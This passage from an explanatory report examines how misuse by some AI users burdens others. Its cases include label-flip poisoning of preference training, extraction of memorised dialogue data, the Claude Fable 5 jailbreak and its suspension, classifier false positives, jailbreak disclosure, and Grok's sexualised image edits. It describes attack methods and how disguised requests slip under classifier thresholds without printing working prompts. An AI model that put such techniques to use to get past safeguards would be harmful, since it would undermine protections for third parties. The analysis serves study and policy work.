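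Theory doesn't settle how many ratings an attacker needs to mislead a model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds preference data may need a large amount of it. The paper also describes an attack that reverses a small, carefully chosen part of the existing ratings. An ordinary user can add ratings but can't reverse other people's, so the proof, which is the more reassuring result, is closer to her situation.

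### When a model memorises a conversation

A rating often gives the provider the whole conversation as well as a vote, and many services also train on conversations that nobody has rated. This creates a different risk, since the model may memorise part of the text and repeat it to a stranger. (Faults in the servers can also expose text while a request is being handled, without any training.)

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from what comes before it. Suppose a training conversation contains a ten-digit phone number. A random guess has one chance in ten billion of being right, but a model that has learned to give each correct digit a 90 percent probability will produce the whole number about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). For the number to reach another person, the provider has to select the conversation for training and fail to filter out the number. Someone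 then has to write a prompt that brings it out, either by accident or while searching for private data.

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) tested chatbots that carry out defined tasks and record what the user wants as a set of values, such as a name. When the researchers gave the bot no part of a record to start from, up to 67 percent of the single values and up to 26 percent of the complete records they extracted actually came from the training data.

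These percentages measure how often an extracted item was genuine, and the share of customers whose details leaked could be much smaller. The bots also had a narrower job and far less varied training data than general chatbots like ChatGPT or Claude, so the rates are weak evidence about those systems. The results do show that a model trained on dialogues can reveal details from them to someone who has no part of the original record.

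The researchers traced some of the memorisation to repetition. Developers often split a dialogue into turns and train on each turn together with the turns before it. The opening message of a ten-turn conversation, including any name in it, then appears in ten training examples. Memorisation was weaker where the same prompt could lead to many different replies.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that developers can remove the problem without making large models less accurate, because these models seem to reach their best accuracy by memorising their training data. Variety among users adds to the problem, since a model that learns how each person differs from the rest can more easily connect a name with what that person wrote.

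### What the providers' terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both train on some consumer conversations and let users refuse this use. Their terms in the summer of 2026 differed mainly in the details.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | May use them for training unless the user opts out | May use them for training if the user's setting allows it |
| Rated chats | May train on the entire conversation, even after an opt-out | Stores the entire conversation for up to 5 years and may train on it |
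| Private mode | Does not train on temporary chats | Does not train on incognito chats |
| Business products | Does not train on them by default | Covers them under separate commercial terms |

The second row is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that someone who has turned training off can still submit a whole conversation for training by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. A person who marks a bad answer at the end of a long chat about her health may think she is sending only the rating, when her feedback can include the whole chat.

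Anthropic introduced its present arrangement in 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described the arrangement as giving users a choice, which new users make when they sign up. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now use chats unless people disabled the setting. The two descriptions are compatible, but the default matters because many people never change default settings. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms that the choice was still in place in July 2026.

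According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats that users let it train on for up to five years, in a form that no longer identifies them. It removes deleted chats from its storage systems within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, it may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. It may also use flagged chats to train its safeguard models, whatever the user's training setting.

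Opting out doesn't undo earlier training. Anthropic stops using a person's old and new chats in future training runs, but the chats remain in any run already under way and in models it has already trained. Turning off training at OpenAI doesn't delete anything, and the company's *Data Controls FAQ* tells users to delete chats or accounts separately.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Both companies justify training on conversations by its benefits to other people. Anthropic promises "better models for all users", along with safeguards that flag fewer harmless conversations. OpenAI says that shared content improves its models' general capabilities and safety. Neither company reports how much one person's conversations add, but some improvement is plausible. People who opt out also get the improved model, without contributing their conversations.

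The person who supplies a conversation normally isn't paid for the benefit to others, which makes it an external benefit, while the risk of a leak falls mainly on her. Suppose her conversation is worth *b* to each of *N* users, including her, and exposes her to an expected loss of *c*. If she thinks only of herself, she will share it when *b* is greater than *c*. Users as a group gain whenever *Nb* is greater than *c*, which can be true of many conversations she would rather keep private. This is the best argument for a default that includes people unless they object, but it doesn't make that default fair to someone whose details leak, because the other users' gains don't compensate her.

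Her loss may not be an externality. If she understood the risk and accepted it in exchange for a better model, it was part of her bargain with the provider. If she overlooked the risk, the loss was an internality, a harm she did to herself by mistake. But people also paste in messages from friends, notes about patients and letters from clients. If the model later repeats those, it harms someone who never agreed to the risk and may not have an account.

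A provider can reduce the risk and keep most of the benefit. Removing a phone number or a patient's name barely affects a model's skill at coding or reasoning, so other users lose very little. Anthropic says that it filters or obscures sensitive data before training. The findings on task bots suggest that providers should also reduce repeated text, because repetition made memorisation worse.

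## The reported jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

A malicious rating or a memorised phone number affects other users only after the provider has trained on it, but a jailbreak can affect them much sooner because it gives the provider or a government a reason to change the rules at once. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found and reported a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Within days, the US government had restricted the model and Anthropic had switched it off for all users. Anthropic restored it nearly three weeks later with a stricter safeguard classifier, which blocked more harmless requests than the old one.

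### From release to suspension and back

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to selected companies. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, and Anthropic wanted these companies to repair their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had more, went to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both versions share the same underlying model. Only Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

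Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was stress-testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

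On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that put both under export controls. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

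The order required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5, in any country, but did not forbid Americans to use it. The law firm Steptoe explains that US export rules treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to foreign engineers working in California, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available, so users lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over the next best model they could get.

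Herrera and Nolan found Fable 5 still offline on the evening of 18 June, although some websites claim it returned that day. A few hours earlier, an Anthropic executive in Seoul had told reporters that he expected it back "in the coming days". On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) confirmed the same day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, describe a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

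### Two views of how serious it was

The government saw a threat to national security. In his letter of 12 June, which Freifeld reported for Reuters, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials had asked the National Security Agency to review the jailbreak, and the agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). Administration officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos 5. If that was right, anyone who knew the workaround could use those abilities,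 and a deadline measured in minutes was easier to defend.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said the administration then issued the order reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call.

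Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. On 12 June it said that the vulnerabilities were few, simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also pointed out that outside organisations, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

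Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system normally ask, and that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions. But Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration, so the concern was shared across party lines.

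The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what people could already get elsewhere, while officials were concerned with what it implied about the safeguards on an unusually capable model. Even a jailbreak that produces little could justify that concern, because someone who gets past a safeguard once may be able to get further. Still, the officials' accounts in the press give no example of Fable 5 doing something that weaker models could not. Anthropic's evidence is more specific, though the company ran the tests itself and had a lot to lose. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the company is the only source for this claim. The public evidence favours Anthropic's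 account of what this jailbreak did, but it doesn't show what a more determined attacker could have done.

The jailbreak may not have been the whole cause of the order either. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to the list of those with access to Mythos. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Amazon's finding may therefore have brought forward an order that some officials already wanted. (Whether a government's response should count as the finder's externality at all is a separate question.)

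### How a classifier draws the line

A safeguard classifier can score each request on how likely it is to be harmful and block those at or above the provider's threshold, so a stricter setting means a lower threshold. Retraining can do better than lowering the threshold, because a more accurate classifier lets through fewer harmful requests and also blocks fewer harmless ones.

Legitimate and malicious requests overlap in cybersecurity. A company scanning its own code for flaws may type the same words as a criminal scanning that code. After Fable 5 came back online, Anthropic published a four-category list of what the model's classifiers should block.

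| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

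An activity is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders need it. Anthropic blocks high-risk dual-use activity, even though security professionals do it every day, because the classifier cannot identify who is asking or verify whether they have permission.

The large fraction of blocked requests in the third row is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests it knows are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

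The margin is meant to limit the harm a jailbreak can do. Suppose, for example, that requests become dangerous at a score of 0.6 and a disguise lowers any request's score by 0.2. If the threshold is also 0.6, the disguise lets through requests that would otherwise score between 0.6 and 0.8, all of them dangerous. If the threshold is 0.3, it lets through requests between 0.3 and 0.5, none of them dangerous. The jailbreak still works, but it unlocks only things the provider didn't much mind people having. Anthropic says every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June was of this minor kind.

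That protection burdens other users whether or not anyone is attacking. In the example, the system always rejects everything between 0.3 and 0.6. In its archived launch post, Anthropic admits that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users.

Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. To help find those patterns, it began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Some customers had chosen services that store nothing, so the monitoring reduced privacy for people who had done nothing suspicious.

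### What the repair cost other users

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

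Because nearly all requests are harmless, wrongly blocking even a small percentage of them can affect many requests. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At first, its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. After the provider tightens the classifier, it catches 99 percent of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones.

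| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 990 | +40 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 49,995 | +39,996 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 8.7% | 1.9% | −6.8 points |

The provider could truthfully announce that it had cut missed attacks by 80 percent, but users could rightly complain that it was blocking five times as many innocent requests and that about 98 of every 100 blocks were mistakes.

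Each additional harmful request stopped costs about 1,000 additional harmless ones. In general the ratio is

extra harmless requests blocked per extra harmful request stopped = ((1 − h) / h) × (Δf / Δd)

where *h* is the harmful share of all requests, Δf is the rise in the false-positive rate and Δd is the rise in the share of harmful requests caught. In the example *h* is 0.0001, Δf is 0.004 and Δd is 0.04. If ten times as many requests were harmful, the same change would cost only about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. A restriction that makes sense while a jailbreak is spreading can become a bad bargain once attackers have moved on.

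Whether 1,000 to one is too many depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A blocked user of Fable 5 still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which may be nearly as good for a simple bug but much worse for a hard one. If a fallback wastes 20 cents' worth of people's time on average, the tighter setting is worthwhile when the average harmful request it stops would have done more than $200 of damage. Help with an attack on a hospital would do far more damage than that, but help that any other chatbot gives freely might do almost none, even if the classifier correctly recognises that the request is about hacking.

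By that reasoning, the benefit of the June repair depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which was disputed. If it exposed Mythos-level abilities, the repair fixed a dangerous vulnerability, and the extra blocks may have been a minor inconvenience by comparison. If it exposed only what other models already offered, as Anthropic maintained, the repair prevented very little harm, and programmers put up with false positives mainly so that the government would allow the model back.

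The 99 percent figure describes single attempts, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding, 100 attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Because repeated attempts can still succeed, the company combines its classifiers with monitoring, which can pick out an account that keeps trying.

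Repeated requests also work against honest users, since each one is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per request, about 4.9 percent of sessions with 50 harmless requests would include at least one wrongful block. At 0.5 percent, 22 percent would. These figures again assume that errors are independent, but in practice the blocks would cluster in the sessions of people whose work resembles hacking. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust-based AI access* reports that Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in under 5 percent of sessions on average, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken blocks. This average is a poor guide to any one user's experience, because a security engineer may trigger the classifier every day and a novelist may never do so.

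*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's warning, but the biology complaints probably had another cause, because Anthropic had blocked nearly all biology since the launch.

### Loosening the biology and coding blocks

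The biology block came from Anthropic's own testing rather than a reported jailbreak. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the tests had shown the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. Legitimate research is hard to tell apart from such work. For example, scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 at once with a very broad classifier rather than delay it for weeks or months while improving the classifier. A biology student who met the block in June was therefore affected by a precaution against what some users might do, while a programmer who met the new coding block in July was affected by a response to something particular researchers had found.

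In the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85 percent. People can now ask Fable 5 to explain lab results, symptoms and school biology, and it can give health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

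Anthropic did not say how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses compared with the old one. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85 percent came from better separating dangerous requests from harmless ones and how much from accepting more risk. The company's description suggests it was mostly better separation, which is encouraging for other users. If so, at least some false positives come from a hurried classifier, and time and expert attention can remove them.

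Anthropic loosened the coding blocks in September with a new version of the model, Fable 5.1. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a rule change rather than better accuracy, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. It still can't develop exploits for them, except for vetted professionals in a separate access programme.

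Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic allowed most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to obtain. This fits Anthropic's claim in June that finding vulnerabilities was ordinary defensive work, but it doesn't prove it. Anthropic made both the claim and the later decision, and Amazon's report had also included one piece of exploit code.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

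In June, Anthropic and the government had no common standard for deciding how bad a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed one with four criteria, and it is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
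| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the technique works on | One narrow target | Many targets or methods |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | It takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

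The fuller draft adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is. Reviewers may raise the level when the formula seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

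The scale gives Amazon's finding opposite ratings depending on whose account is used. Anthropic says weaker models did the same things, which would make the capability gain zero and the jailbreak level 0. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened the full abilities of Mythos 5, which would put it near the top. The scale can't settle that dispute, but it does show that the most helpful experiment would be to give the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to other public models, and have someone independent compare the results.

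Independent grading matters because a developer has reason to rate jailbreaks of its own models leniently. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports the proposed scale but notes that companies like to boast about how well their models withstand testing. It calls for published criteria and, ideally, an appeal to an outside expert.

Measuring every jailbreak against what other models offer has another weakness. If five companies' models all have the same gap, each company can point to the other four and score its own gap as zero. This is a reasonable way for one company to decide what to fix first, since closing its gap alone would barely inconvenience an attacker, but it is less reasonable for the industry as a whole because all five could close the gap together.

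### Why reporting a jailbreak helps other users

Using a jailbreak affects others very differently from reporting it. Someone who uses one for an attack harms the victims directly and may later harm fellow users by prompting a restriction. There is little public evidence that this happened with Fable 5. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result.

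Reporting a jailbreak benefits other people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows of the technique. The fix protects potential victims of an attack and lets other users keep a capable model that the provider might otherwise have had to restrict more severely. Users of rival models can benefit too, since one technique often works on several models.

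Someone who reports a jailbreak gets little of the benefit, much as people who share conversations for training aren't paid for improving the model. A researcher may get nothing for weeks of work, and may also take a legal risk, because searching for jailbreaks usually means breaking the provider's usage rules. As a result, people will report fewer jailbreaks than would be best for everyone.

Companies could correct this by paying for reports and making them safe to submit, but most do neither. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical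 and similar weapons, but participants must sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their findings, even after a fix. It is unclear whether such an agreement would let a researcher warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave work on testing AI models, so they would also benefit from better reporting channels, but their comparison with ordinary software is persuasive. Since 1988, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States has accepted reports of software flaws, arranged repairs among the affected companies and then published the details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearing house for AI, which would notify every affected developer at once and pay people who find flaws from a fund that the developers contribute to.

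The Fable 5 episode could make companies less open about jailbreak reports, or more open. A developer that saw a rival's best model go offline for weeks because of one report has a new reason to play down the next report it receives. Anthropic responded by opening a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement, send the same report to other companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for the reports.

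The programmers whose harmless requests now went to Opus 4.8 had not found or used the jailbreak, and they had no say in how Anthropic fixed it. Someone who reports a jailbreak usually has no say either, because the provider chooses between a narrow fix that takes longer to build and a broad one that is ready sooner but blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's most valuable product was offline and the government was waiting, so the company had strong reasons to release a broad fix first and refine it later.

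## Restrictions on all users after misuse by some

According to Anthropic, nobody had shown that the Fable 5 jailbreak caused any harm before the restrictions began. Misuse of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), caused harm on a huge scale before xAI restricted it. Around New Year 2026, some users had Grok edit photographs of real people to undress them. By mid-January, xAI had removed features for every Grok user on X, Musk's social network.

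The misuse of Grok first harmed the women and children in the photographs, many of whom may never have used it. Their harm was an ordinary externality, though a serious one. Users who had done nothing wrong then lost access to part of the tool. That loss is a much smaller harm, but it is the only one of the two that is a spillover between users.

### What Grok's users made

People on X can ask Grok's account for an image, which the account then posts publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that, from late December, users flooded the account with requests to edit real photos of women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each estimated the scale.

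| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok made | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| What the estimate covers | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of adults and children |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million (41%) | About 3 million (65%) |

CCDH sampled 20,000 images, used an AI tool to find the sexualised ones and scaled up the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts. Its estimate of 3 million sexualised images therefore includes pictures of people Grok invented as well as altered photos of real people.

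CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children. It based this estimate on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure a fifth higher or lower, even if the tool classified every image correctly. The low end would still be more than 18,000 images in eleven days.

### How xAI narrowed the tool

At the start of January, X's safety team warned of consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that xAI then limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers on 9 January. According to DW, the aim was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool.

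On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that this applied to every user on X, including premium subscribers. X also said it would stop people from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) instead described both restrictions as applying only where such images are illegal. On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block was not working yet.

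A restriction can be broad in whom it covers or in what it forbids, and the two kinds affected innocent users very differently. Under the subscriber rule, a free user who wanted to brighten a photo of her dog lost the tool altogether, while a subscriber could still use it to undress a colleague in a photo. The editing block covered everyone but didn't affect most people, because they had never wanted such an edit. It did affect users such as a swimwear shop whose model had agreed to the pictures, or a man editing his own beach photo. X announced no exception for consent, presumably because Grok can't tell whether the person in a photo has consented.

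The block on generating new images depends on where the user is, so a person in a country without such a law could still make a picture of someone in a country that has one.

If xAI had built in the editing block before anyone misused the tool, the swimwear shop's loss would not have been a spillover, just as the nurse's medicine warnings were not. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that existing European rules on the risks of large platforms should have helped prevent the scandal.

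Regulators were slower than xAI. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January and can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In an October update, Ofcom (2026) said it had gathered its evidence, on matters such as how X assessed the risk of illegal content and handled users' reports, but had not reached a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December.

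The January restrictions had left gaps. According to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), Reuters found that Grok continued to produce sexualised images of people even when the user said that those people had not consented. By October SpaceXAI had also stopped UK users of the separate Grok chatbot from viewing, generating or sharing pornography, and had barred its companion characters from sexually explicit conversations. These limits go well beyond pictures of real people, and also prevent British adults from having explicit conversations with invented characters, which have no victim.

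### The European ban on undressing tools

The Grok affair also changed the rules for people who use other image generators. The European Parliament had called for action against undressing apps in November 2025, before large numbers of images appeared on X, and in March 2026 it added a ban to its position on the EU's AI Act. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that Parliament and member states provisionally agreed on the ban in May. It took effect on 2 December.

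The EU ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's consent. European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that a general-purpose system may stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports that the law firm Taylor Wessing thinks the ban can apply to everyday image generators if people can predictably produce such images with them and the safeguards are inadequate. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Even a careful provider that has never had a scandal now has a strong reason to block borderline edits, so its European users will have some legitimate edits blocked too.

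The ban may not cover pictures of people in bikinis, which were part of the reason for the outcry, because the Parliament's description mentions only intimate parts and sexual acts. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

Enforcement of the ban started badly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the first day, according to a German think tank cited by Politico and relayed in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to apply the AI Act. 444 cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that 181 undressing sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025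 and March 2026.

A person who wanted to undress a colleague in a photo could therefore use one of these sites instead of Grok, while the swimwear shop stayed blocked. Limiting Grok was still worthwhile, because Grok had made this abuse free, easy and instantly public on a large social network. But the limits prevented fewer abusive images than Grok stopped making, because people made some of them on other sites.

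### The deleted ChatGPT conversations

In 2025 ChatGPT users lost the ability to permanently delete their conversations because of unproven misuse by some users. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging that it trained models on their articles without permission and that people use ChatGPT to read those articles without paying. The publishers argued that OpenAI should keep deleted chats because users who got around a paywall this way would be more likely to delete the evidence.

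Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused a general preservation order in January 2025 but granted one on 13 May. Her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later she denied OpenAI's request to reconsider, repeating a hypothetical she had put to the company in January about a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT, hears of the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything.

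OpenAI replied that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, more than enough for a representative sample. But a large sample doesn't help if people delete selectively. Suppose that 100 of a million chats contain a copied article, and users delete 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Copied articles then appear in about 2 of every 100,000 remaining chats and about 80 of every 100,000 deleted ones, although the true rate is 10. A larger sample of the remaining chats would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. If users deleted both kinds equally often, the remaining chats would give the right rate and OpenAI would not need to keep the deleted ones.

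So the dispute depended on whether copiers deleted more, and on this point OpenAI had a good case. In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had produced no evidence that anyone except themselves had tried to extract their articles from ChatGPT, and none that such people deleted their chats. The Times had conceded that its own examples did not reflect how an average user behaves. The order also covered businesses that build products on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, even though the theory made no sense for them because they can't select individual logs for deletion.

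OpenAI also said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data had nothing to do with their claims. By that figure, at most 6 chats in 100,000 were relevant, and people who had deleted chats about an illness or a marriage could fairly ask why so few should affect them. But that could still mean up to 60,000 relevant chats in every billion, which helps to explain why the publishers persisted.

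The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright. The court therefore changed the rules for other users based on a reasonable guess about what some users would do. If that guess was wrong, the lawsuit alone caused the change, not any user's misconduct.

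Under the order, most users lost control over their deleted chats, although no one read them. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most API customers, but not to the Enterprise and Edu versions or to businesses with an agreement that OpenAI stores nothing. OpenAI kept the deleted chats in a separate system open only to a small legal and security team. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang stressed the chats would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

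To replace the guess with evidence, the court in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* also ordered OpenAI to search two samples of chats for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", then compare the counts. Only the outside lawyers may see the results.

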